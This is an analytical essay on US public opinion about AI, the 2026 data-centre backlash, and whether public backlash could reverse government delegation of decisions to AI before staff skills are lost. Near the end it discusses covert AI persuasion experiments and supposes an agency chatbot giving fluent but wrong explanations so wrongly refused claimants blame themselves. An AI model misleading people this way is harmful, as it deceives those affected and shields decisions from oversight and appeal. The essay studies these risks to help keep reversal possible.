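The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records for almost 12 years before most of them knew about it and could form an opinion. The public is much more aware of AI. In a survey of 1,330 Americans from February and March 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 78 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67 per cent had used it at least a few times in the past month. Only 17 per cent expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years, while 42 per cent expected it to be bad.

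### What people think of AI

By October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent thought it was good, according to an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Seventeen per cent called AI extremely bad, while 2 per cent called it extremely good. Sixty-three per cent of Democrats called it bad, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans.

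Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys on AI and found a negative lead in every one, though its size depended on the question. In the Pew Research Center's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

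Pew's figures suggest that most of the turn happened three years ago. The share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and has barely moved since. In YouGov's polling, negative views of AI rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in the three years to spring 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. The questions differ, so both trends could be real. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 may have decided only later that AI's effects are bad, which would raise YouGov's figure and leave Pew's unchanged.

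Some worries have grown. The share of American workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 per cent in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Concern about AI's effect on the environment also increased over the past year (PBS News, 2026, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Young adults have become warier of AI too, which Park (2026) links to fear for their jobs in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

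Americans are gloomier about AI than people in most other countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent in the United States. Worldwide, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford data cited by Axios. But people were generally pessimistic about jobs and inequality in the 37 countries covered by *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

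### Using what they dislike

Americans have kept using AI while their opinion of it has worsened. Pew found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in July 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025. Adults under 30 were the most likely to have used it, at 58 per cent. McClain (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that this age group is also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

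One reason is that people judge AI's effect on their own lives more favourably. In the October poll, 50 per cent said it was good for them personally and 49 per cent said it was bad, a much closer split than on its effect on society. People may also feel they have little choice. If a student who thinks AI is ruining education gives it up alone, she will fall behind without improving anyone else's education, so she might reasonably use AI every day and still vote to restrict it.

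The Affordable Care Act gained defenders once people had something to lose, but using AI has not yet made Americans content to leave it unregulated. Even among those who expect AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it. But people who want AI regulated in general may object when a particular rule takes away a tool they rely on.

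### Is the reaction thermostatic?

Most of these polls measure how people feel about AI, but the thermostatic model is about what policy they want. Asking whether AI is good or bad for society doesn't show this, just as asking people whether they like the army wouldn't show whether they want a larger defence budget.

Questions about the speed of AI development come a little closer to measuring the relative preference (R). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. The share saying "too quickly" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. Like R, these answers compare what people want with what they have, but companies set most of the pace, and a person can think they are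 moving too fast without wanting the government to act.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's question is the best available because it has the same form as the spending questions Wlezien used. When asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65 per cent of respondents said too little, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much, so net support for more regulation was plus 57. Majorities of Democrats (77 per cent), independents (72 per cent) and Republicans (53 per cent) said too little.

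A single poll shows that the typical American wants more AI regulation than there is, but it can't show whether that wish would weaken if the government regulated more. To find out, pollsters would have to repeat the question after the law changed and allow for changes in how dangerous AI seems.

Comparing states would help separate a law's effect on public opinion from the effect of other events. Suppose net support for regulation is plus 57 in two states, and one passes a strict AI law. During the next year, an AI accident frightens the whole country. Net support rises to plus 65 in the state without the law and falls to plus 48 in the state with it. Without the law, support in the second state would probably have risen by 8 points instead of falling by 9, so the thermostatic response is about 17 points. If net support had reached plus 65 in both states, the law would have made no difference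 to support for regulation.

Growing demand for regulation would not by itself confirm the thermostatic model, because the public's preferred level of regulation (P*) may have risen as AI became more capable and more threatening. If the policy level (P) is instead the share of official decisions that machines make, a thermostatic public would want less delegation to AI as governments delegated more. Pollsters could test this by regularly asking whether public agencies should use AI for more or fewer decisions than they do now. Asking whether AI is good or bad in general would be a poor substitute.

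People who don't follow AI policy also have little party conflict to guide them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than President Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

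The parties in Congress are further apart on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, than on other AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (keen to accelerate it). The parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If Atkinson and colleagues are right that people use the party in power to guess which way policy is heading, Americans can do this more easily for data centres than for the rest of AI.

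### How much does AI matter to voters?

Widespread dislike of AI has not made it a priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 1,502 registered voters said which of 13 issues they cared about. AI came last, although half thought it was moving too fast. The poll was for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in a low ranking. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

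Only weeks before the midterm elections on 3 November, NBC found that 3 per cent of voters considered data centres the most important issue facing the country. In its exit poll, however, 56 per cent counted AI and data centres as at least a major factor in how they voted for Congress, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The two NBC results are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that voters mainly worry that data centres will raise electricity prices, so many may have named the cost of living as their top issue with data centres partly in mind. The issue probably counted for more than the 3 per cent figure suggests but less than the 56 per cent figure does.

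Voters sided against the data centre industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states by most counts, though Reason counts 39. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities and bans on data centres using more than 25 megawatts in four others. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project.

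Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these places were not a random sample. Some of the measures were only advisory, and one, in Kansas, was about battery storage. But polls of much larger populations find opinion leaning the same way.

| When (2026) | Who was asked | Opposed a data centre in their area |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | US citizens (Annenberg) | 49%, with 30% neutral |
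| May | US adults (Gallup) | About 70% |
| August | US adults (University of Massachusetts) | 65% |
| November | Midterm voters (NBC exit poll) | 76% |

The polls in the table used different methods, so they do not establish a steady rise in opposition. Annenberg offered people a neutral answer, which lowers the share opposed, and NBC asked only people who had voted. Opposition was strong as well as broad. In the Gallup poll, 48 per cent strongly opposed AI data centers in their area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

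It is much less certain that the issue won the elections for the Democrats. They took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who had campaigned against the building boom. But Trump was unpopular on many other issues, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats had less to gain from the issue.

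CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre near them and still voted Republican. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring rapid AI development. To judge whether those records mattered, we would have to compare the losers with similar Republicans who kept their seats. If most Republicans in close races had such records, most of the losers would too, even if no voter cared about AI.

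### Where policy moved towards the public

Policy has followed opinion most clearly on data centres. New York introduced a pause on them in 2026. On 21 September, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. Six weeks later he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Like Truman on meat control, Abbott acted before the vote, when he could still hope to influence the result. Developers also cancelled a record number of projects in the first three months of 2026 as communities resisted them, according to data cited by Axios, though the record may partly reflect an increase in proposed projects.

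Many of the election promises have yet to become law. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until the state passes rules on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session in which it could pass them ends in mid-2027. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that James Talarico, the incoming U.S. senator from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. But the exemption is state law, so a U.S. senator can't repeal it.

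The most striking vote on AI came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. The proposal, part of a budget bill, would have put financial pressure on states not to regulate AI for up to ten years. The result was consistent with polls on regulation, but senators also faced pressure from governors and attorneys general of both parties, who wanted to keep their states' powers, and from child safety groups. The vote created no rules but left states free to make them, and California and New York soon passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

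Some cities have stopped using AI systems. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and use AI to read licence plates and recognise features such as make and colour, so that police can search for a vehicle. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, were among the cities that dropped the cameras in 2025. Opponents objected largely because federal immigration agents might use the records.

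### Where policy moved the other way

Flock says its new contracts outnumber its losses by about ten to one. The company has an incentive to reassure customers and investors, and one contract with a large city may cover more cameras than ten with small towns. If the ratio is roughly right, though, the policy level is rising nationally while falling in the places that make the news, and a list of cancellations would misrepresent the trend.

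The European Union has gone furthest in regulating automated decisions about people, but in July 2026 it postponed that part of its AI Act. The duties for high-risk AI cover systems that screen job applicants, assess benefit claims or help the police, among others. They were due to apply from August 2026 and will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties have not been repealed, but agencies and companies will have at least 16 more months to build such systems into their work before the duties apply. American polls can't show whether Europeans minded the delay.

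Colorado did something similar on a smaller scale. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and in 2025 its legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted to leave states free to pass AI laws, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

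*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost after receiving $4.5 million from the industry, and her opponent's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". But the laws that governments postponed were technical and drew little attention. Campaigners would find it much harder to make an advertisement about when the AI Act's high-risk duties start.

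### Is the backlash about decisions at all?

Organised opposition to AI mostly targets data centres. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their views on local data centres in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life, including noise (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). Similar objections would apply to a noisy factory that used as much water and power.

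A data centre has features that helped people stop other measures quickly. Neighbours can see it and share its costs, and they often have a chance to object before anyone builds it. They can also reject it without having to find a replacement. An insurer or welfare office needs no planning permission to start using a model to assess claims, and each person affected may receive only a letter.

Restricting data centres could still slow delegation by making computing power scarcer. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict them hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. But a welfare office can use a model running in another state, so a local ban does not protect residents from automated decisions. Developers may also build elsewhere.

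People have opinions about delegation, even if they seldom organise around it. In the October poll, 62 per cent, including 68 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans, saw a high risk that people will become unable to decide things for themselves without AI. That is almost as high as the 65 per cent who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and nearly twice the 33 per cent who saw a high risk of human extinction. However, the question is about people becoming dependent on AI, which could happen even if governments delegated nothing.

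About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) discusses this result alongside fears that powerful models could escape human control and harm humanity. But this result is also ambiguous, because some respondents may have been thinking of that risk and others of automated decisions, such as loan refusals.

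The most direct evidence comes from healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding on insurance claims, the listed task most like an official decision about someone's benefits.

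Yam and colleagues also found that people generally accepted AI in administrative and medical tasks as long as a human reviewed its work. An agency could appear to meet that condition by having an employee approve each decision without really checking it.

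## Would backlash undo AI delegation made in a crisis, or come too late?

Officials who approve an AI system's decisions without checking them may eventually forget how to make those decisions themselves. When an agency hands work to AI in an emergency, its ability to take the work back can decline while the public is still finding out what has happened. Backlash succeeds if:

time to notice + time to gain political force + time to legislate + time to unwind < time to the point of no easy return

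Both sides of the inequality count time from the day the delegation begins. People notice when they learn of the system or the harm it does. Opponents gain political force when someone with the power to end the system wants to end it. Unwinding means moving the work back to people. The right-hand side is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how burdensome reversal is and how much of that burden those in charge will accept.

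### Two worked cases

Suppose an epidemic floods a welfare agency with claims, and the agency lets an AI system decide them. It has 1,000 experienced claims officers and does not replace those who leave. Suppose also that the government would pay to return to human decisions as long as half of the officers remained, because they could train others, but would refuse after that. If a share *a* of the officers leaves each year, the point of no easy return comes after:

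t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − a) years

In the first case, the agency announces the system, and everyone receives a decision in the same week. The officers move to other duties in the agency, and 8 per cent leave each year, so the delegation becomes hard to reverse after 100 months. In the second case, the agency tells nobody and encourages its officers to take redundancy. Forty per cent leave each year, so the delegation becomes hard to reverse after 16 months.

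These staffing figures are invented, but the other delays come from real reversals. It is seldom clear when opposition became strong enough to matter, so the table combines the delays for political force and legislation. The median time from disclosure to reversal was 24 months for the English exam grades, Total Information Awareness, Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits and the American phone records. In the table, unwinding takes six months, about as long as the 2015 law gave the National Security Agency to stop collecting phone records in bulk. The hidden system stays hidden for four years, roughly as long as the Dutch one did.

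| Months | Visible system, staff kept | Hidden system, staff gone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0 | 48 |
| Political force and legislation | 24 | 24 |
| Unwinding | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **30** | **78** |
| Point of no easy return | 100 | 16 |

The first reversal succeeds almost six years before it would have been too late, while about 810 officers are still there to take the work back. The second fails because it comes more than five years too late. Only about 130 officers remain when the public learns of the system, and fewer than 50 when the government agrees to end it.

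In both cases, whether the reversal comes in time depends on how quickly the agency loses officers. If the visible system's agency lost them as fast as the hidden system's agency, its reversal would come 14 months too late. The hidden system's reversal would succeed with 22 months to spare if its agency kept officers as well as the visible system's agency did. The same comparison can be made for each historical case, with six months added for unwinding.

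| Delays taken from | Total months | If 8% of staff leave a year | If 40% leave a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades (England) | 6 | In time | In time |
| Total Information Awareness (US) | 27 | In time | Too late |
| Robodebt (Australia) | 58 | In time | Too late |
| Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | 80 | In time | Too late |
| Bulk phone records (US) | 170 | Too late | Too late |

Visibility matters most when it makes reversal very fast or very slow. A reversal as fast as that of the exam grades would succeed even if staff left quickly, and one as slow as that of the phone records would fail even if they left slowly. Visibility also lets an agency lose more staff and still reverse the delegation in time. In the worked example, the limit was 24 per cent of officers a year for the visible system and 10 per cent for the hidden one.

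The model probably overstates the chances of reversal. All five historical measures ended, but the surveillance now carried out under Section 702 was still running about 21 years after the public first learned of it. An agency that can process claims cheaply may also take on more of them. If the caseload doubled, taking the work back would require all 1,000 officers, and the agency would no longer have them. People may also be slow to object, since most supported most pandemic measures while the danger lasted. Eighteen months without opposition would raise the visible system's total from 30 months to 48, still well within the limit.

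### Why backlash might come in time

Americans are already hostile to AI, so opponents of delegation made in a crisis would start with some public support. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that demands for government intervention have historically grown as new technologies alarmed the public. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it was not on Gallup's list of voters' main concerns when he wrote.

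Even if he is right, this hostility would mainly shorten the political stages. If it cut them from 24 months to 12, the hidden system's total would fall from 78 months to 66, still far beyond its 16-month limit. A claimant can dislike AI without knowing that software refused her claim. Public hostility could still help indirectly, by giving journalists and legislators a reason to look for such systems.

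The end of the emergency should also help reverse the delegation, because it removes the original justification, but agencies can find another. British officials found new uses for wartime identity cards, and an agency that adopted AI to cope with a surge in claims could keep it because it is cheaper. Claimants who get an answer in minutes instead of weeks may want to keep it too. Their preferred level of AI decision-making would then stay high after the emergency, and a thermostatic public might have nothing to correct.

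A sunset clause doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm, so in the model its expiry date replaces the time backlash needs to start, gain force and produce legislation. But the date has to leave enough time to unwind the delegation. In an agency losing 40 per cent of its officers a year, if the power expired after two years and unwinding took another six months, the unwinding would finish 14 months too late. The power would have to expire within ten months. Legislators can also renew a power repeatedly, as Congress did with Section 702, particularly if they learn at the deadline that nobody is left to do the work.

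AI may also make some failures easier to see, because a faulty update to a shared model can affect every claimant at once, whereas a thousand claims officers make different mistakes on different days. As with the English exam grades, the victims could then compare their results, and the delegation might be easier to reverse than an ordinary bureaucratic error.

Many faults would look more like Robodebt. Suppose staff wrongly refused 10 per cent of valid claims and an AI system wrongly refuses 11 per cent. That is 10,000 more mistakes per million valid claims, but no single claimant could notice the change. To detect it reliably, an auditor would need to recheck about 15,000 claims decided by staff and another 15,000 decided by AI. A newspaper that collected several hundred cases of wrongful refusal could not show that the system was worse than the staff it replaced.

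### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave a more general reason why people respond late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

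An emergency can make the dilemma worse. New technologies usually spread gradually, so later users can learn from earlier users' mistakes. In a crisis, a government may go from no use to national use within weeks. Greece put Eva into service at every border entry point in a single summer. By the time anyone has studied the results, the system may no longer be easy to change.

Collingridge also thought competition made technologies harder to change, because rivals put their effort into improving the same technology and the alternatives disappear. Experts whose careers depend on the technology may protect it from criticism. Large systems that need specialised infrastructure are especially hard to correct, even when they are cheaper to run.

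*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned them up. They could do so because regulators understood how exhaust caused harm, even when the engines were new. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but operators built precautions into equipment, training and daily routines.

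Some errors in automated decisions are equally familiar. An auditor can check whether a claimant was entitled to a benefit without understanding how the model works, and Robodebt's fault was a simple misuse of averages. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the loosely defined technologies that are hardest to regulate, because one name covers so many different activities. The catching-up it describes succeeds only if the damage done in the meantime is not permanent. A car's owner can fit a cleaner exhaust years later, but a claims department that has closed can't take its work back when the audit is published.

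*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He recommended choices that would be cheap to correct if they proved wrong. When the cost of correction was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he favoured several small systems over one large one.

### Removing a model that is already everywhere

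Besides staff, technology already in use can be an obstacle to undoing delegation. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported jointly on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The two Republican chairmen compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress did not order its removal until 2020, and eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

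Early warning may not be enough. In the Huawei case, Congress noticed the problem from the start, and the political stages still took about eight years.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's warning as saying that Chinese models, once established, would take several years and billions of dollars to remove. But in their foreword, the chairmen use the years and billions to describe what happened with earlier Chinese technology, and write that replacing an AI model "can take months of work". They worry more about finding the models. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin, which makes it much harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast.

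Replacement within a few months would be consistent with the six months in the worked cases. But the search has to come first, and the foreword doesn't estimate how long it would take. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models and support for American ones, so they also had a reason to stress the harm delay would do.

Their remedy would not reverse a delegation. An agency that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would still have a machine making its decisions. Returning those decisions to people would require officers, offices and working procedures as well as new software, so it would probably take longer than the months needed to replace a model.

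### Fewer people to take the work back

The skills needed to reverse a delegation can start to disappear before AI takes over any of the work. Kulveit and colleagues use the term anticipatory disinvestment for people and firms ceasing to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks that AI will soon assess all benefit claims has little reason to train as a claims officer. The agency then finds it hard to recruit, which gives it another reason to use AI. In the worked example, this could leave the agency with 700 experienced officers instead of 1,000 on the first day. At a loss of 8 per cent a year, the number would fall to 500 in only about 48 months. The agency could still switch off the AI then, but it would have too few experienced officers to take over the work.

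Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to discourage reversal. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose customers to faster rivals, and a country that does so in defence may fear falling behind its enemies. Even a government that regretted delegating decisions to AI in wartime might refuse to take them back before its rivals did, and a public that felt threatened might support that refusal.

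This argument is strong for armed forces and for companies in competitive markets, but weak for most public services. A welfare office has no foreign competitor that will take its claimants. The finance ministry may press it to match other agencies' costs, but a government can decide to pay more for human judgement, as it already does for juries and appeal hearings. Backlash is therefore more likely to undo delegation in a welfare office than in a missile defence system, even if people feel equally strongly about both.

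### Would governments still need to listen?

The worked cases assume that strong enough opposition changes policy. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could undermine this assumption. They start from the state's reliance on citizens to do the work that generates taxes, staff its offices, and serve in its police and army. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.

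AI could do more and more of this work, and its profits could replace most of the tax that workers pay. Automated surveillance could help a government stop protests early, and automated police or weapons would not hesitate to act against a crowd. Officials would still hold elections, but they might rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and report on their effects. Companies that profited from this arrangement could spend some of the money to preserve it.

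Their closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs less from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it can ignore more of its people.

In Soroka and Wlezien's equation for how policy responds to opinion, this would be a fall in *d*, the strength of politicians' response. Suppose a policy stands 40 points above the public's preferred level, and that level stays the same. If governments remove a tenth of the remaining excess each year, half of the original excess is gone in six to seven years. If they remove only a hundredth each year, halving it takes 69 years. The public could be just as unhappy in both cases, and a pollster would find nothing wrong with public opinion itself.

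There are good reasons to doubt that people would automatically lose political power if they were no longer economically useful, because votes can give them power that doesn't depend on their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Older Americans forced Congress to repeal most of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act within 18 months of its passage. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived.

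Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those rights have never had to survive in a state that needed almost nobody. They expect such a state would find it easier to take civil liberties away. This is plausible, but no existing case can test it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or some kinds of work stayed with people, governments would keep more of their reasons to listen to the public.

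For the next emergency, the loss of staff is the more immediate danger. Most governments still depend on taxing workers, and an agency could lose its claims officers in two years while that remains true. The argument about disempowerment matters more for delegations that last for decades, or for a series of crises in which each government faces a slightly less powerful public than the last one did.

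### A backlash against the wrong target

Backlash could also come in time but target something other than AI delegation. Opponents of AI in the United States have organised mainly against data centres, though Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* suggests that this local movement could spread to national AI policy. It describes the industry preparing for that by funding political groups, including Leading the Future, which reportedly received $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If the movement does spread, it would already have organisers, donors and allies in office, so it would need less time to gain political force.

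But an angry public might settle for stopping a data centre. A government under pressure has an incentive to offer the concession that is easiest for it, and a pause on data centres would leave the welfare agency's system running. In the timing model, opponents would have acted before the deadline, but on a policy that was not their main concern, and they might be too tired or too satisfied to start again.

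Legislators might instead ban too much. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that rules for loosely defined technologies can cover harmless activities while missing dangerous ones. A law against "AI decisions" might stop a hospital from using software to translate for patients, yet allow a repeat of Robodebt, which relied on ordinary arithmetic. Legislators would do better to regulate the decision, for example by requiring evidence before an agency demands repayment, whatever tool it uses.

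Backlash could realistically go too far, since some American states cut emergency health powers below their pre-pandemic level. A similar reaction to AI might produce a ban that stops a future government from using a system like Eva to find infected travellers. A thermostatic public should eventually want some banned uses back, but the ban's supporters could block their return through the same veto points that once protected the delegation. The correction might then come only after the next epidemic.

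A backlash that goes too far is still easier to correct than the loss of a workforce. A legislature with the votes can repeal a ban in a day, and firms outside the country will probably have kept the technology working. Replacing 500 experienced claims officers would take much longer, because new staff have to be hired and trained and then gain experience.

### Could AI persuade people not to object?

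All these arguments are based on the assumption that AI does not influence public opinion. If AI systems can change what people want, delegating power to them might weaken public opposition to that delegation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved it 4.6 points more.

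The advantage came largely from speed. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

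AI could also change what people did. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who talked with professional fundraisers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than those who discussed something else, while those who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. In a separate comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

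But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. They had also arranged the conversations themselves, and few people spend 14 minutes debating public policy with an AI in ordinary life.

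For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

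Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question measure, the effect was small but statistically detectable. The single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, 40 per cent of those assigned to the secretly biased chatbot never saw it mention a basic income. But people who gave it more chances were no more persuaded, so rarity was not the whole explanation. Passing remarks are also much less persuasive than long arguments. Users of the biased version were slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

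The second experiment is the better guide to public opinion as a whole because it is closer to how people use chatbots. An effect of this size would barely reduce support for more regulation. If 1 per cent of Americans switched from saying the government had done too little to regulate AI to saying it had done about the right amount, net support would fall from plus 57 to plus 56. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect a biased chatbot by comparing its answers over time.

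The study does not rule out larger effects. It changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study. On the other hand, the study used an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and opinions on AI regulation might be harder to move.

An agency's own chatbot could be a greater problem than a general one. People whose claims are refused have good reason to contact the agency about the decision, so its chatbot would have more chances to persuade them. If it gives them a fluent, detailed and wrong explanation of why the refusal was correct, they may not appeal or tell a journalist. It would only have to persuade them that the mistake was theirs, not change their politics, and many of Robodebt's victims believed they were at fault without any chatbot telling them so. Neither experiment tested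 this situation, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results give reason to worry about it, because their participants were poor at telling when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

AI could also help the claimant. An independent chatbot might tell her that the refusal looks wrong and draft an appeal, and a charity could use AI to find a pattern in thousands of refusal letters. People would then notice wrongful refusals sooner. Much depends on whether people can get advice from a system the agency does not control, and whether the agency has to give reasons that another system can check.

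### Keeping reversal possible

Governments can improve the odds by making opposition form faster or by keeping the staff in place longer. A public register could speed up opposition by listing each system, the decisions it makes, how many it has made, and how often people overturn them on appeal. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of their AI systems since 2020. The House chairmen have proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would help agencies find the systems they wanted to remove.

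A register alone would not be enough for the hidden system in the worked example. If it cut the time to notice from 48 months to 12, the total would fall from 78 months to 42, still over the limit of 16. A rule that held staff losses to 15 per cent a year would extend the limit to 51 months, but without the register the total would still be 78. With both measures, the total would be 42 months, nine months within the limit.

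Agencies could preserve skill by giving people a random share of the cases. In the theoretical model of *The enrichment paradox*, doing a fifth of the work without AI was enough to keep a capability recoverable, though real agencies might need more or less. Random selection would also let auditors compare human and AI decisions fairly. Even 2 per cent of a million claims would give them 20,000 human decisions, more than the 15,000 needed to detect the one-point rise in wrongful refusals. An agency could also practise switching the system off for a week each year, which would show whether six months is a realistic estimate for unwinding the delegation.

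Someone must have the authority to act on what these checks reveal. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) calls this authoritative corrigibility, meaning that a well-supported challenge can reach a body with the power to change what an agency does. An advisory panel is not enough if the people who control the contracts can ignore it. The body also needs options other than keeping the system as it is or closing the service, such as modifying the system, changing the supplier or returning to a simpler process. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals lacked this authority because it could cancel one person's debt but could not stop further debt letters from going out.

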